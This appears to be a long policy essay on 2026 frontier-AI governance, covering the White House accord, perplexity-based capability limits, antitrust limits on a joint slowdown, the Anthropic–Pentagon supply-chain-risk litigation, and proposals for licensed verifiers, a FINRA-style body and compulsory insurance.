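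Anthropic's Dario Amodei has defended laws like SB 53 as a first step that gives legislators evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that this approach is too slow given Amodei's own forecast that extremely powerful AI could be one or two years away. Amodei has since proposed binding federal rules, but the objection still applies to anyone who would require only transparency.

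### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

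The text is about a page long and describes four layers of control. On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; adopt minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
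| An internal team that checks the controls | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent external auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board of directors | "Aim" to review compliance by January 31, 2027 |

Under this schedule, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to be audited against. The Accord sets no level of acceptable risk, and the companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had a similar weakness.

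Trump called the AI Responsibility Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that advertised controls it did not have might be at risk under the laws against such practices. Those laws would punish a false claim, but not a weak standard that the company had described honestly. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that the signatories would consider turning the measures into law only "over time".

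### Who chooses the measure?

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

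If a model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). Lower perplexity is better. For a text of two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. A model that predicted both words with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity is a single number that takes little computing power to calculate and leaves less room for argument than a threshold such as "two years of progress in one". But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that a perplexity limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

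Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to make a model with a perplexity of 4 much better at breaking into computers. The model may predict ordinary text no better than before, so it would stay within the limit while becoming far more dangerous. Anthropic had met this problem in its own policy. In 2023 it suggested tracking models by their "cross-entropy loss", the logarithm of perplexity, but only to decide when to test them for dangerous abilities. For improvements after the initial training, it went by how much time had passed, and in 2025 it still had no better way to measure them.

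Kaplan's technical objection therefore seems sound. But Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to obey the limit. A limit on perplexity would most restrict whichever company relied most on predicting text better, and outsiders know too little about unreleased models to say which one that is. A public rule-setter could reduce the gaming by running the test itself on secret texts and adding direct tests of dangerous abilities. It would need access to the models and would still have to decide how much ability is too much, which no measure can settle.

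### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

If no company will pause alone, an alternative is for them to pause together. In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. But US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could be one.

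On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will have to prove an actual agreement, and showing that several executives expressed similar opinions may not be enough. The Accord could give later plaintiffs stronger evidence, since its signatories have promised to meet and set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns.

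Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges, but the court held that competitors may not justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Antitrust law does allow many shared safety standards, so AI companies could probably agree more easily on how to test a model than on when to stop building one.

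Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A waiver would reduce the legal risk, but it could also let the largest developers discuss in private how hard to compete. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Jointly asking for legislation is much safer for the companies, because US courts generally protect competitors who petition the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition.

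## Who should set the rules when the government is the user?

In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on its AI model than the Pentagon would accept. Critics of self-regulation usually fear the opposite, that developers will choose rules that are too lax. The Pentagon banned the model from its systems and from its contractors' military work, and two federal courts then reached different results on whether the Pentagon had acted legally.

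### From a contract to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The next year, the company supplied a version for national security work, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that attack without a human decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts of the same size, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*.

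That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration calls the Department of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a prohibition. Later an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's role in an overseas operation, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

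On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label usually given to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both essential and too dangerous to use.

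Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, when he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

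### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. The table draws on the California court's order and on the National Law Review's account of the ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
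| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon could reasonably prefer a "clean break" |
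| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had given it no chance to respond before the ban. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot reach a deployed model or see what the military asks it. To change Claude, it has to train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before using. By the time of the ruling, government lawyers had stopped defending Michael's main claim and argued instead that they could not trust the company. They also conceded that no statute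 allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon, still thinks she gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to sell to it, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

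Judge Gregory Katsas took that concern seriously in the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion. He read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control" and reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

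Judge Lin called Anthropic's prohibitions purely contractual, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them once it had delivered Claude Gov. Judge Katsas focused on the period before delivery, when Anthropic decides what a model will refuse. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas also said at the May hearing that the AI would be "totally different" three months later. A test of today's model may therefore give little assurance about the next one, although the Pentagon can test that one too before switching to it.

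Katsas's worry is reasonable even if the supplier means well, because a weapon that fails at the wrong moment is equally dangerous whatever the reason. His reading of the statute is harder to accept, because nearly every software company controls how its product works. The National Law Review points out that the Pentagon could now designate a provider merely for being able to cut off customers who don't pay. The act requires the secretary to find that removal is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority accepted Hegseth's judgement on both points.

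Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only similarly deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats.

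The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, and the statutes' different wording explains most of the difference in results, but not the disagreement about retaliation. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and acted only when the company refused the clause. Lin noted that no one at the Pentagon had called Anthropic's restrictions a risk in the two years they had been in place, and that Hegseth made his threat only after the dispute had reached the press. Both accounts fit the dates, so the refusal and the publicity may each have contributed.

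On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and the case was still open that month. Meanwhile, contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work, but other federal agencies may use it.

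### Michael, Amodei and Rozenshtein

Michael's argument is about democracy. In February he told reporters that the Pentagon would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". He wanted safeguards "tuned for military applications", and gave the example of a drone swarm attacking a base too quickly for a person to react. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Amodei, so it is fair to ask why his view of surveillance should limit what elected officials may do.

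Michael has sometimes overstated how much Anthropic forbids. On November 20 he told CNBC that the company bans battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's general usage policy contains such bans, but only the two prohibitions remained by the time the talks failed. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company had allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development.

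Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He defends the prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude is not reliable enough to run them alone, and that such uses are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He defends the prohibition on mass surveillance on the grounds that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

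An invented example illustrates his point about the law. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy records of the movements and purchases of 10 million people. If an analyst needs an hour to turn one person's records into a profile, profiling everyone would take 5,000 analysts a full year. If a model can do it for five cents a person, profiling everyone would cost $500,000. The high cost of profiling used to protect most people, and the model almost eliminates that cost without any change in the law.

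A developer's expertise supports Amodei's argument about weapons better than his argument about surveillance. Anthropic knows a great deal about how Claude fails, which is relevant to whether Claude should control a weapon. But the Pentagon can run its own tests, and how many mistakes to tolerate in a war is a question about acceptable risk. Anthropic's engineers can explain how cheap surveillance has become, but they have no special authority over how much privacy Americans should keep. On that question, Amodei relies mainly on a supplier's right to decline to sell. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company's model.

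Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Congress should set these rules. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published a week before the ban, objects to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO". He would not want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. But he also distrusts the administration's promise to stay within the law, and notes that "lawful" covers much more now that software can watch millions of people at once. In his view, Anthropic may keep its conditions, the Pentagon may buy elsewhere, and "neither side gets to conscript the other".

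To separate the principle from the people involved, Rozenshtein imagines a different president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI as a supplier because it refuses to support civil rights enforcement. Many people who sympathise with Anthropic would want that president to be free to do so. They could still oppose the designation, which goes well beyond changing suppliers. Rozenshtein filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

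The three men disagree mainly about what should happen until Congress acts. Michael thinks the military may do whatever the law does not forbid. Amodei thinks a company may withhold its product from uses that the law has not caught up with. Rozenshtein would let either the military or the company walk away, but he doesn't think a deal between them can replace a law. If Congress banned large-scale AI surveillance of Americans, Michael's own clause would extend the ban to every Pentagon AI contract, because such surveillance would no longer be lawful.

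### When the user also writes the rules

When a developer cuts corners, the usual remedy is a public authority that can restrain it, but that remedy is much weaker if the government is also the user. Michael cited surveillance laws that Congress had passed, but on autonomous weapons he relied on regulations "promulgated for years in the Department". For those weapons, "all lawful uses" therefore partly means all uses that the Pentagon permits itself. The Pentagon can rewrite its regulations, much as Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

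Neither side's proposal gave the decision to an independent body. Under the Pentagon's clause, the military would decide how much risk to take wherever Congress had set no rule, and its own lawyers would usually interpret the limits. Under Anthropic's terms, the company would set two of the limits and decide on exceptions, but it could not check compliance because it cannot see how the military uses Claude. Hobbes's objection to people judging their own case applies to the Pentagon at least as much as to Anthropic.

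Anthropic's financial interest did not obviously favour its prohibitions. The company estimated that the government's actions, if they all stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A company that cared only about money would probably have signed. A reputation for principle may still attract customers and staff, and the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, though many things could explain that rise.

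Kant's objection to unilateral rules does not depend on greed, so even an honest Anthropic would lack a public mandate to make military policy. However, refusing to sell something is different from imposing a rule on everyone. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal does not change military policy. Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors. If only one company could supply a model the military needed, its terms would in effect become national policy, and Michael's complaint would be much stronger.

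A refusal can also act as a modest check on government, as Madison hoped rival ambitions would. Anthropic's refusal brought a private negotiation into the newspapers and the courts, where the Pentagon had to give reasons. This check works only if companies can afford to refuse. A large company can afford to lose a $200 million agreement, but under a designation it also loses the defence contractors who used its product in their work for the Pentagon. Suppliers who expect that penalty may accept any terms or avoid military work altogether. Rozenshtein thinks this makes the designation self-defeating, because Anthropic had been more willing than most AI companies to work with the military and was the first frontier developer on its classified networks.

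### What contracts and statutes can do

| | Private contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | The parties that signed it | Every supplier, and the government itself |
| Time to adopt | Weeks or months | Often years |
| Detail | Can reflect one model's known failures | Usually general |
| Duration | Until it ends or the parties change it | Until Congress changes it |
| Publicity | Often confidential | Public text |
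| Enforcement | Lawsuit, end of supply, refusals trained into the model | Courts, inspectors, hearings, control of the budget |

A contract can protect people before a majority in Congress agrees on a law. It can also be more precise than a statute. A company that finds its model confuses ambulances with military trucks could forbid using that model to choose targets, then lift the ban once tests show that a later model can tell them apart. Congress could hardly amend a statute for every new model. A contract also lets a company's managers and engineers stay out of work they consider wrong, even if the majority disagrees. A statute could protect that freedom or take it away, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

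The weakness of a contract is that it doesn't bind other suppliers. Suppose the Pentagon can choose among four developers, and each has a 50% chance of insisting on a ban on mass surveillance. If they decide independently, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one will supply the Pentagon without the ban. If the developers agreed to insist together, they might face an antitrust claim.

Without the full contracts, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms restrict the military more. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons and no "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These sound like the limits for which the Pentagon excluded Anthropic,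 but the wording may differ. For example, a contract that defined "mass surveillance" as surveillance that is already illegal would add very little. In an internal memo later published in the press, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's February deal as "safety theater", but he may be biased because OpenAI is a rival.

Even strictly worded limits are hard to enforce. A company that cannot see how the military uses its model will probably not learn of a breach unless somebody leaks it. Training the model to refuse would work even if the company couldn't see how it was used, but Katsas treated the ability to do this as the supply chain risk. After his ruling, a developer can either write a limit it cannot enforce or build one into the model and give the Pentagon grounds to exclude the company.

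A statute would apply whichever company supplied the military. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, and what companies must or must not build into them. It could also require public reports on how the military uses AI. Such rules would also apply to a model the Pentagon built for itself, which no vendor's terms would cover, and they would stay in force after a change of president.

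But a statute also needs enforcement, which is difficult when much military and intelligence work is secret. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that interception of their communications was "certainly impending". A ban on mass surveillance would face the same difficulty unless Congress also gave an inspector or a court access to the records. Contract terms could still help under such a law, for example by requiring the Pentagon to keep logs that an inspector could read.

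### What Congress has done

Congress already writes detailed rules for military purchases, partly through its annual defence legislation. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, Congress had required some reports and set up some oversight structures for military AI, but had not decided which uses the military may pursue. In October, The Vanguard USA mentioned a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Incident reports would help Congress find out what had gone wrong, but they would not settle whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Like the Risky Research Review Act, the bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends.

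There is some support for going further. OpenAI says it backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, and that a company's role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Such a law would be hard to draft because reasonable people disagree about both of Anthropic's prohibitions. Rozenshtein notes that intelligence agencies may need AI to find real threats in public information, and that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some situations. Congress could deal with Michael's example by allowing automatic defences against incoming drones while requiring a human decision before any attack on people, but it would then have to decide what the defences may do when the drones are launched from a truck with a crew inside.

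## Can private verifiers or an industry-funded body stand between developer and state?

Congress cannot settle details like that one for every new model, so several proposals would give much of the work to private bodies between the developer and the government. The government could license competing inspectors, the industry could fund a single standards body, or the law could require developers to buy insurance and let the insurers inspect them. In all three designs, developers would pay for the examination.

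### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of competing inspectors with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. She calls it a regulatory market. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), it works roughly as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than it already is with other tools.
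2. Private firms apply for a licence by showing that their methods would achieve the outcome.
3. Each licensed firm turns the outcome into technical and organisational requirements and tests its clients against them.
4. Every developer must hire one of these firms but may choose which. A developer in good standing with its verifier is in good standing with the government.
5. The government monitors the verifiers and can suspend or revoke their licences.

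Hadfield argues that AI companies and industry committees now decide how much risk is acceptable, which she calls a democratic deficit. Governments let them do so partly because of a technical deficit, the lack of an established science for measuring a model's risks or reliably reducing them. She would first return the decision about acceptable risk to the government. Competition is supposed to help with the technical deficit, because a firm that invents a better or cheaper test can win clients and attract investors.

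A verifier could also win clients by being lenient. Hadfield replies that it would lose all its clients if the government revoked its licence, and that it could afford more expertise than an agency whose budget depends on politicians. She thinks private verifiers are probably no more likely to be captured than public regulators, and may well be less likely.

The threat of losing a licence works better on a verifier with many clients. Suppose a verifier earns the same profit from each of *n* clients, and one of them will leave unless it gets a lenient report. If the government catches and closes a lenient verifier with probability *q*, then over a single year leniency pays unless *q* is greater than 1/*n*. The chance of being closed must therefore exceed 2% to deter a verifier with 50 clients, and 50% to deter one with two. A smaller chance would deter a verifier that thinks further ahead,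 because it has more to lose. But the largest AI developers are so few that their verifiers would depend heavily on each of them.

The government also has to be able to recognise a bad verifier. Hadfield points out that officials can judge results without knowing the best way to achieve them. This is true of car accidents, which happen often enough to count. But suppose the yearly risk of disaster is 0.1% among a good verifier's clients and 1% among a careless verifier's. The careless verifier would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster. Officials would have to judge its methods instead, which requires some of the expertise they were short of. Hadfield accepts that the whole design depends on the government's ability to regulate the verifiers.

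Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, proposed a voluntary version. As *Liability for misuse of models* describes it, the law would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if they met the standards of a licensed private body. This protection would give companies a reason to join but remove one of their reasons to be careful, so a weak standard could leave the public worse off than no standard at all.

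Fathom, which campaigns for private inspectors, turned Ball's idea into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general, but the bill failed in 2026. Connecticut passed a more cautious law that spring, creating a pilot programme in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Their certification would help a company in court, but an injured person could still try to prove that a certified model was unsafe. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

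### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require verification for the largest developers, those that over three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

The bill's goal is for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident involving the model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This resembles the 2% threshold in the earlier release example, which weighed all the benefits against the whole loss. But the bill doesn't explain how to estimate the probability of a disaster or how to compare deaths with economic gains, so whoever chooses the method would largely decide how much risk is acceptable. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so the bill would not settle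 the dispute over military uses.

Developers would write their own safety frameworks, subject to federal minimum requirements. A firm that wanted to be an independent verification organization (IVO) would submit a plan describing its tests and methods. An under secretary of commerce could approve the firm only after finding the plan adequate and the firm independent of the AI industry.

The IVO would then examine the developer's framework, internal controls and models, including models that only the developer's staff use. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to judge whether it was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have to tell the commerce secretary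 within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

The bill is weakest on money. It requires developers to "retain" an IVO, but it has no rule on who sets the fee or when a developer may switch IVOs. For a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its framework, it forbids payments that depend on the result, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. It also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a disaster, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary, because a small testing firm could not risk a claim for billions of dollars, but this protection means a careless IVO could lose little except its licence.

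The government could revoke that licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives an IVO a good reason to document the problems it finds. The industry has resisted the idea, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends.

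### A FINRA for AI

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body instead of competing verifiers. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private organisation that makes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how the AI version would develop:

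1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough would count as a frontier model.
2. It would write tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception, at first in consultation with developers and later on its own. It might update them every three months.
3. Developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release.
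4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.
5. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

Most of the money would come from the industry, because the body would need expensive specialists and computing power. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose models anyone can download and modify. Hassabis wants federal oversight, but he doesn't specify who would appoint the board, who could dismiss it or who would decide how much risk is too much. Unless a statute set the acceptable level of risk, the body would decide it whenever it set a pass mark.

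The proposal was popular with the industry. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it. Even David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, preferred it to direct government regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

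The White House was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by August, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body of this kind.

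Outsiders were less enthusiastic. In CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accuses the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel". Senator Bernie Sanders demands binding rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Gomez has a commercial interest, but his worry is reasonable. A board dominated by three companies could choose tests that suit their own models, or set requirements that only they could easily afford to meet.

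### How FINRA is governed and how it has performed

FINRA has much less freedom than the term "self-regulation" suggests. Congress wrote the underlying securities laws, and the SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can remove its board members for serious misconduct. FINRA's public board members must outnumber those from the industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, although critics worry that the public members may also have or acquire conflicts of interest. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, but in Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that it probably cannot expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

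An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably need a similar public reviewer. It would also need a statute. Without one, the companies might face accusations of illegal collusion, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026). The SEC is the only federal agency that Congress has explicitly authorised to delegate powers to bodies like FINRA, and its expertise is in financial markets.

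FINRA's record is mixed. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them now and then than spend enough on compliance. In 2021 FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA had labelled none in the first year, although public records suggested at least 13 candidates. SLCG works for people in securities lawsuits, so it may be inclined to find fault with regulators. A committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that FINRA had missed warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. But the SEC had also missed or neglected them for years, so this failure does not show that a public agency would have done better.

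The comparison also makes the AI proposal look stronger than it is, because FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and would lose little of its budget if one broker refused to pay. A body with six members paying equal fees would lose a sixth of its budget if one left, and a large developer could credibly threaten to leave as long as membership was voluntary. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from the financial record that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

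### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance. The legislature would decide what developers are liable for and how much cover they must carry. An insurer would write safety conditions into the policy, inspect the developer or hire an inspector, and charge a higher premium for a riskier model. The developer could look for another insurer, and the insurer could refuse to renew the policy. A developer that no insurer would cover could not release its model.

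The developer would still choose and pay its examiner. But an insurer that overlooked a danger to please a client would have to pay for the damage, whereas an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be immune from most claims.

In the earlier release example, a company with $2 billion to gain and only $20 billion to lose would accept a 10% risk of a $400 billion disaster. Suppose the law requires $80 billion of insurance, and the insurer knows the risk, *p*, and charges a fair premium of *p* × $80 billion. Including the company's own potential $20 billion loss, its total expected cost is *p* × $100 billion, so it breaks even at a risk of 2%, which is also society's break-even point. If the law required $380 billion of cover, the company would accept a risk of only 0.5% and hold back some products worth releasing. The amount of compulsory cover can therefore determine the acceptable risk, even if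 legislators think of it as a financial detail.

Insurers might also invest in safety measures that no single developer would pay for. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but the owner gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers most of the street saves money on all the houses. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses a stronger version, in which the law makes developers share liability for one another's disasters. They might then set up a mutual insurer, as many large law firms have done, and watch one another more closely. America's nuclear utilities already have a similar arrangement.

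The nuclear example also shows the limits of private insurance. Each American nuclear site carries about $500 million of private liability cover, and contributions from all the utilities raise the total to roughly $16 billion, a fifth of the $80 billion in the example. An insurer can also go bankrupt, so it has no more reason than the developer to guard against disasters beyond a certain size.

Insurers also know little about AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and others have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or whether promised safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature,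 and even then insurers mostly priced the risk and never developed a way to verify customers' security. A law that forced AI companies to buy cover would create demand for inspections, but insurers would still lack the knowledge they need. They might do well with frequent, moderate losses, such as fraud by AI agents, but poorly with a kind of disaster that has never happened.

### When firms choose and pay their examiners

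| | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act | Hassabis's standards body | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Congress, in general terms | Unclear; probably the body itself | The legislature, through liability rules and the amount of cover |
| Who writes the standard | The developer writes its framework; the IVO proposes tests for federal approval | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The insurer |
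| Who tests | The IVO | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The insurer or its inspectors |
| Who pays | Presumably the developer | Mostly the industry | The developer, through premiums |
| Who can dismiss the examiner | The government can revoke its licence; the developer can probably replace it | Unclear | The developer can change insurers |

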